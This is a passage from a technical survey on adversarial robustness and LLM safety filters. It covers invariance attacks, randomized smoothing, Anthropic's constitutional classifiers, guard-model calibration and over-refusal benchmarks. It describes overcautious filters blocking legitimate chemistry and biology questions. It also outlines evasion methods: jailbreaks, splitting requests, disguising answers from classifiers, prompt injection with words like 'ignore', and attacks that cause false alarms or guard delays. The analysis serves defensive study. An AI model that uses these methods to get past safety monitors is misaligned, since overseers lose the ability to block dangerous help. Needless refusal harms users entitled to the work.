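In this case the developer would notice a problem, because robust accuracy could not exceed 50% if the classes were equally common. But suppose every weapon in the dataset is at 1.3. A threshold of 0.65 then gives perfect ordinary accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at ε = 0.6, yet the classifier misses every weapon between 0.5 and 0.65. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this error can go unnoticed with real datasets because they leave out many inputs that people could label.

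Choosing a smaller ε does not fully solve the problem for images, because pixel distance corresponds poorly to what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean size of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognize. A classifier that ignores all changes of this size misses the pineapple, and one that reacts to some of them may also react to meaningless noise. Adding a weapon to the corner of a large photograph raises the same difficulty, because it changes few pixels.

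The conflict would disappear if there were a measure of distance that always put an image closer to images in its own class than to images in any other class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the images, because a program that had one could give any image the label of its nearest labelled example.

### Digits that people relabelled

To test whether robust networks make this error in practice, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST digits without using any network. For each digit, their program found the closest training image from another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards that image within a limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new class.

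People agreed on a new class for 55% of the digits when the program could change a limited number of pixels, typically about 25, by any amount. The rate was 21% when the program could change every pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, and 37% when the limit was 0.4. For digits altered by hand with a limit of 0.4, the rate was 88%.

The next table shows how often three networks agreed with people about digits whose class had changed.

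| Network | About 25 pixels changed | Every pixel, up to 0.3 | Every pixel, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Binary-ABS, which reduces each pixel to black or white, reportedly had 60% robust accuracy at a limit of 0.4. It misclassified 92% of digits that had been altered within that limit so that their class changed. The percentages for the 0.3 limit are based on few images, and the undefended network also did badly there, but the direction of the effect is consistent. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with larger limits, the networks agreed with people less often. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based attacks than undefended networks.

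A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't stop a classifier from keeping its original label when the correct label has changed. One network came with a proof that at least 87% of its test predictions were correct and could not change under perturbations of up to 0.4. On 100 digits altered by a program within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On digits altered by hand, the match fell to 12%. The proof was valid, but it applied to the original labels, which were often wrong for the altered digits.

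Jacobsen and four colleagues had earlier reported the same success rates, 55% and 21%. All five also wrote the later paper, so the agreement is not an independent replication.

MNIST is unusual because networks can withstand very large perturbations on it. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can mislead people, about three times the usual limit of 8/255. Some defences aim to withstand changes of 32/255, and excessive invariance is therefore a clearer danger for them. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well as perturbed ones made the MNIST networks agree with people more often, but those trained to withstand large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

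### Randomized smoothing

Random noise becomes more useful when the classifier also adds it at prediction time. In randomized smoothing, the operator makes many copies of an input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, classifies every copy and outputs the most common answer. If that answer would win a share p of an unlimited number of votes, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean size below

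R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the output. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier for thresholds, and R is the certified radius. The guarantee holds for any underlying classifier because a small shift of the input can change the vote shares only gradually.

| Noise σ | Winning share p | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.52 |

More noise raises the radius only if the network still recognizes the image. But the operator can certify a large radius only by adding noise, because estimating p from a finite number of votes limits the radius to a small multiple of σ. If 1,000 votes all agree, the operator can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius is only 3.8σ.

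Smoothing requires the network to classify noisy images, and it has to train on them to do this well. Results from Sutton and colleagues suggest how much accuracy such training loses. Training with uniform noise of up to ±0.5, which has a standard deviation of 0.29, lowered accuracy on pairs of classes from 93% to 89%. Noise with twice that deviation lowered it to 84%. The loss with smoothing is probably larger, since the network also has to classify noisy images after training.

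Sutton and colleagues object that methods of this kind would need exponentially many samples to find one that crosses the boundary. This is true when the noise is only a few times as large as the distance to the boundary, but smoothing uses far more noise. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.05 from a flat boundary and σ is 0.25. The noise then has a typical Euclidean size of about 14, or 280 times the distance. The correct class wins only 58% of the votes, and the formula gives the correct radius of 0.05. The main drawbacks of smoothing are lower accuracy and the thousands of predictions needed for each input. A large certified radius can also extend past the point where the true class changes, as it did for the certified MNIST network.

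### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

An operator who has both an accurate network and a robust one could try to use each where it does best. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, do this without training either network again. Their system mixes the two sets of probabilities:

p_mix = (1 − α) × p_accurate + α × p_robust

where α is between 0.5 and 1. It relies on a difference in confidence. Robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary networks are often extremely confident about adversarial examples.

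MixedNUTS removes the accurate network's misleading confidence by setting its temperature to 0, which gives its predicted class a probability of 1. The robust network then overrides that prediction only if the probability it assigns to its own top class exceeds the probability it assigns to the accurate network's choice by more than (1 − α)/α, or 0.67 when α = 0.6.

Suppose an unaltered photograph shows a dog. The accurate network predicts "dog", while the robust network gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.40. "Cat" leads by only 0.05 in the robust network, so the mixture outputs "dog". Now suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the accurate network predicts "dog", while the robust network gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.05. "Cat" leads by 0.80, so the mixture outputs "cat".

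MixedNUTS also applies a nonlinear function with three adjustable parameters to the robust network's logits to widen the difference between such cases, because a single temperature would treat confident and unconfident predictions alike. On CIFAR-100, the mixture was 7.86 points more accurate on unaltered images than the best robust network without mixing, but its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. On CIFAR-10, it had the smallest accuracy loss in Bunzel's comparison at 8/255, 4.3 points below the best ordinary network.

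A temperature of 0 also masks the accurate network's gradients, so Bai and colleagues adapted their attacks to get around the masking and used them alongside AutoAttack. Anyone who changes the mixture would need to repeat the tests with those attacks.

The mixture is also easier to attack than the robust network alone, because the attacker only has to fool the accurate network and reduce the robust network's lead below the required level, without changing the robust network's prediction. The defence therefore needs right answers to rank above wrong ones, as abstention does, so a robust network trained with label smoothing might be a poor choice for it.

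Mixing can't remove every trade-off. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is equally confident whether it is right or wrong. The mixture would have to use the same classifier for every input. It would get 95% accuracy with this one, or almost none under attack with the other. Mixing helps with photographs because a robust network's confidence on them differs between right and wrong answers.

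## False alarms and missed attacks in language-model safety filters

Companies that offer large language models often run a separate classifier, called a guard model or safety filter, that checks conversations and blocks harmful ones. Choosing a good threshold for this classifier is hard because harmful requests are rare, a miss could be catastrophic, and almost every false alarm affects someone who has done nothing wrong. Attackers also keep looking for jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on both kinds of error in its filters.

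### Teaching a filter what is harmless

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers write a constitution, a plain-language list of topics to block and to allow. A language model then writes example conversations on each topic, and the developers train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request. Another scores the answer after every token and stops it as soon as the score exceeds a threshold.

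An early version of Anthropic's safety classifier refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic offered outsiders, called red-teamers, money to break it. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of trying, none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that works on the vast majority of questions in a domain. Retrained classifiers refused only about 1.74% of traffic and also let fewer attacks through on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. The comparison favours the new version somewhat, because the red-teamers had designed their prompts to beat the old one. Even so, the early version's extra false alarms gave it no visible advantage against these prompts.

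A further version covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within several limits on false positives. One limit was that the filters could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The system blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts without the filters and 95% with them. The filters increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals, and the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

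Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers without the examples generated from the list of harmless topics, though they kept a general pool of harmless conversations. Including the generated examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. Harmless examples help to catch harmful requests because the operator caps the false positive rate. In the earlier filter, scores follow N(0,1) for harmless requests and N(4,1) for harmful ones. With a threshold of 3.09, it catches 82% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose one harmless request in 100 is about ordinary chemistry, and a filter trained on too few such examples gives these requests scores that follow N(2,1). To keep the overall false positive rate at 0.1%, the operator has to raise the threshold to about 3.45, and the detection rate falls to 71%.

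In this example the filter still refuses about 7% of the chemistry requests, although it refuses only 0.1% of harmless requests overall. Sharma and colleagues' measurements show a similar concentration of refusals.

| Harmless requests | Share refused because of the filters |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| MMLU chemistry (school and college exam questions) | 1.5% |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
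| GPQA chemistry (graduate-level questions) | 26% |

A chemist could therefore find the filter unusable while most people never notice it. At the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally made fewer false alarms on the two sets of exam questions, which suggests that the filter's limited ability to interpret chemistry causes some of them.

More training data did not always help. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to generate new attacks and harmless requests that resembled them. They left these examples out of the training data for the chemical-weapons filters because many of the "harmless" requests were so close to the forbidden topics that the labels became noisy.

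### Judging the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a harmful request into several harmless-looking parts. They could also get the model to disguise its answer to look harmless to a classifier without access to the question. Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker, but by widely varying amounts. On a graduate-level science test, one attack lowered the model's accuracy from 74% to 49% and another to 32%.

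The successor, an exchange classifier, scores the answer together with the question. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with the older pair, setting both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that get answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

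The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Two later systems that also score whole exchanges had 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries and 1 in 198,000. Pooling all three gives 8 in 993,000 and lowers that probability to about 4%. This calculation assumes that queries are independent, but they aren't, because a red-teamer may send thousands to develop one attack. The campaigns also used different guarded models, and the later ones had higher maximum rewards and some new questions.

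*Safe responses matter* (2026) independently supports using both sides of a conversation. It studies filters for models that process images as well as text, and attributes their false alarms to checking only the input. Its own filter, which uses the model's output, raised fewer false alarms and detected at least as many attacks. The output is useful because a request about a dangerous subject can get a safe answer.

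### Why a first stage can raise many false alarms

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A first-stage classifier that needs little computation checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. The first stage cannot refuse anything by itself.

A two-stage cascade refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it. The second stage alone would also have refused every such exchange, so the cascade's false positive rate can't exceed the second stage's. A false alarm in the first stage only uses some computation, so the operator can set that stage's threshold low.

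Suppose a filter has two stages, a less accurate classifier and a more accurate one that needs three times as much computation. Scores for harmless exchanges follow N(0,1) in both stages. Scores for harmful exchanges follow N(3,1) in the less accurate classifier and N(5,1) in the more accurate one.

| Arrangement | False positive rate | Detection rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier alone, strict threshold | 0.1% | 46% | 33% |
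| Cheap classifier alone, loose threshold | 10% | 96% | 33% |
| Accurate classifier alone | 0.1% | 97% | 100% |
| Cascade: cheap and loose, then accurate | at most 0.1% | 93% to 96% | 43% |

Used alone, the lower-compute classifier is unacceptable at either threshold, because it either misses half of the attacks or refuses a tenth of legitimate users. In the cascade, it does almost as well as the accurate classifier with less than half the computation. The cascade's detection rate depends on whether the two stages miss the same attacks.

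A two-stage cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage misses, so the two thresholds need different data. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, and the second to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second, but still accounted for about 77% of the computation because it processed everything. The whole system needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, although an updated second-stage classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself.

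### Averaging scores over tokens and classifiers

The final version replaces the low-compute classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The model already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation.

A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each token of a harmless answer had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a spurious high score, about 1% of 1,000-token answers would contain one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's logits over neighbouring tokens. Suppose the threshold is 0 and most tokens have a logit of −4. Without averaging, a single token with a logit of 8 would trigger an alarm, but averaging it with 15 ordinary tokens gives −3.25, which is below the threshold. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 2, the alarm still goes off.

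Averaging logits over too long a window can hide a short harmful passage. For example, four tokens with a logit of 2 and twelve with a logit of −4 have an average of −2.5. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, training with a window of about 16 tokens worked best. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, since this requires storing only one number.

They also changed the loss. Each training conversation has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score its beginning before anything harmful has appeared. If half of the conversations with a certain opening later turn harmful, ordinary training pushes the probability towards 0.5 throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at token t by

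e^(z_t / τ) / (sum of e^(z_s / τ) over all scored tokens s)

where z_t is the averaged logit and τ sets how strongly the largest logits dominate. With τ = 1, a token with a logit of 4 has about 3,000 times the weight of one with a logit of −4. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation dominates the loss. Using this weighting and the averaging together worked better than using either alone.

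When the probe's score is high enough, the system passes the exchange to a larger classifier and combines their logits, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45. This helps if the two make different mistakes. For example, suppose each has scores that follow N(0,1) for harmless exchanges and N(2,1) for harmful ones. Each alone detects 14% of harmful exchanges at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At the same rate, the average of the two scores detects 40% if their errors are independent, but still 14% if their errors are identical. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers ranked attacks more similarly than the probe and a separate classifier did, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked best. They chose the weights for this comparison on the test data, which biases the result in the combination's favor, but equal weights did almost as well.

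With averaging, the system can refuse an exchange that the second classifier alone would pass, so the cascade's limit on false positives no longer holds exactly. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though each refused 0.1% of WildChat.

### Refusals in production

The table compares the four systems. Computation is relative to the older pair of classifiers.

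| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computation | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate, 0.05%, comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the older figure comes from a different constitution and a small sample. Their own version of the older pair of classifiers refused 0.073% in production, so a fairer comparison shows a reduction of about a third. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused even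 less than the final design, whose clearest advantage is that it needs less computation.

At thresholds where filters refused 0.1% of WildChat, they refused only 0.036% to 0.073% of production traffic, so a false positive rate measured on one set of conversations may not hold on another. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) derives an upper limit on the false positive rate for a threshold chosen from safe examples, assuming later safe inputs follow the same distribution. The paper notes that this limit does not apply to the share of unsafe inputs that get through.

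A refusal rate also counts correct refusals, so it differs from a false positive rate. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges produce 500 refusals. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the filter caught them all, 100 of those refusals would be correct. Misuse of this kind seems to occur. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* adds that a legitimate scientist and someone developing a weapon could ask many of the same questions, so even a person reviewing the flags might not be able to tell which were correct.

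Anthropic designed these filters and also organized the tests. Its red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the first cascade, but experts outside the reward programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers also found none in 1,736 hours of work on the final system, but the earlier miss makes this weaker evidence that none exists.

### A deliberately wide margin

An operator may accept many more false alarms if a more capable model makes a miss more harmful. Anthropic did so with Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the launch, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune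 (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous outside test, gives an idea of the margin's size. It sent the model 120 multiple-choice MMLU questions, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
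| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

An older model without these safeguards answered all 120. The samples are small, and Anthropic can change the filter at any time, but a block rate of 60% on college chemistry is far above the 1.5% that Sharma and colleagues measured on MMLU chemistry in 2025. The filter also blocked more high-school biology than virology, so at that setting it didn't separate ordinary coursework from riskier material.

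The margin also affected measurements of the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that with the safeguards active, Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. If every blocked question counted as wrong, that drop would mean the filter blocked about four in ten questions.

In many products, a flagged request goes to a less capable model instead of being refused. This makes false alarms less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold under the rule that weighs the harm of each kind of error. If switching models is a tenth as bad as a refusal and misses are far worse than either, the best threshold falls about tenfold. But users don't always get this benefit. In the outside test, which used Anthropic's programming tool, each block produced an error message that could halt a larger automated task.

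In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology part of the constitution, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. This resembles Sharma and colleagues' finding about harmless examples, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic states that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but does not give detection rates before and after the change, so part of the reduction may come from the classifier being less cautious. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

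A miss can also disrupt service for everyone. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable because Amazon had found a way around the model's cybersecurity protections. In the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that the safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than those of another model, Opus 5. The card doesn't give a false-positive rate.

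Language models also refuse requests themselves, so removing the filter would not end false refusals. In its system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that in one set of cybersecurity tests the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones.

### Confidence scores in other guard models

Setting thresholds by the harm of each kind of error and referring cases to reviewers both require reliable confidence scores, which many guard models don't provide. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The models tended to be overconfident and were poorly calibrated under jailbreak attacks. Temperature scaling helped, but a temperature fitted on ordinary conversations may not suit attacks, the inputs that matter most.

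Accuracy is also a poor guide to calibration in safety filters. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence than the paper's own LLaDA-Guard. It also counts wrong answers given with more than 90% confidence. These errors matter when a system sends only uncertain cases to reviewers, because no reviewer will see them.

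Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can leave the operator with no usable threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of such a model's scores were at 0 or 1. Suppose 3% of harmless inputs have a score of exactly 1. Every threshold up to 1 then flags all of them, so the operator can't reach a false positive rate of 1% without switching the filter off. Temperature scaling can't separate the tied scores either. In the paper, limiting false positives to 1% left the reasoning model with only about a tenth of its detection rate. A similar guard that gave only a label had graded scores with an average calibration error of 4.3%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5%.

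*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models give different safety scores to paraphrases of the same content, and that smaller models are less consistent. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores also improved their calibration. Lower input sensitivity is clearly desirable here because paraphrasing doesn't change the correct label.

*UniGuard* (2026) tested whether better calibration helps a guard decide which cases to refer. The guard decided a case automatically if its confidence exceeded a threshold tuned on development data, and otherwise referred it to a person or a stronger model. Without calibration training, the guard's automatic decisions were accurate, but it referred far more cases in unfamiliar settings than it did with the training.

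### Harmless requests with alarming words

Over-refusal benchmarks collect safe requests that look unsafe. XSTest, one of the best known, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026). A typical safe prompt asks how not to "bomb" (fail) a school test. A guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 10 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, a false positive rate of 4%.

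That figure can't be compared with a refusal rate of 0.05% in production, because the benchmark's prompts were chosen as likely to cause mistakes. XSTest can show whether a filter reacts to words or to meaning, but its 250 prompts are far too few to verify a false positive rate of 0.1%, which takes about 3,000. OR-Bench, a larger collection, has a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) used it with a program that recognizes refusals by their wording. A model could get a perfect score this way by answering every safe prompt with useless generalities, and the paper cautions that the resulting rates don't show whether the answers were safe or helpful.

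Detectors of prompt injection have a similar fault. Prompt injection is an attack in which text from an outside source, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to take control of a language model. *InjecGuard* (2024) shows that leading detectors had learned to use words common in these attacks, like "ignore", as a shortcut, and flagged harmless sentences that contained them. The paper calls this over-defence and introduces a test set, NotInject, to measure it. *CAPTURE* (2025) places these trigger words in harmless requests with a realistic context, and uses some of those requests to train detectors. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would still rely on the shortcut and would miss more real attacks. Harmless training examples that contain the trigger words make the shortcut less useful, much as the harmless part of Anthropic's constitution does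 for chemistry.

### Attacks that cause false alarms

An attacker may want a filter to raise false alarms. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that deny service to legitimate users by making a filter block their requests. The attacker either adds adversarial text to the users' prompts or poisons the data used to fine-tune the filter. These attacks produce no harmful content, so a test that counts only successful jailbreaks would miss them.

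A filter that flags more readily is easier to abuse in this way. Raising every harmless score by 0.5 adds as many false positives as lowering the threshold by 0.5. In the earlier example with normal distributions, an attacker who did this would make the filter block about 4 more of every 1,000 harmless requests at the 0.1% setting and 76 more at the 5% setting.

Guard models that write out their reasoning are also vulnerable to delay. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks that make a guard reason for far too long without changing its verdict. The guards produced 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual, and the delay in complete systems grew up to 148-fold. Attack material developed on only one guard model worked against eight. If an operator lets traffic through when the guard runs out of time, the attacker can get harmful content past it. If the operator blocks the traffic instead,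 everyone who shares the guard loses service.
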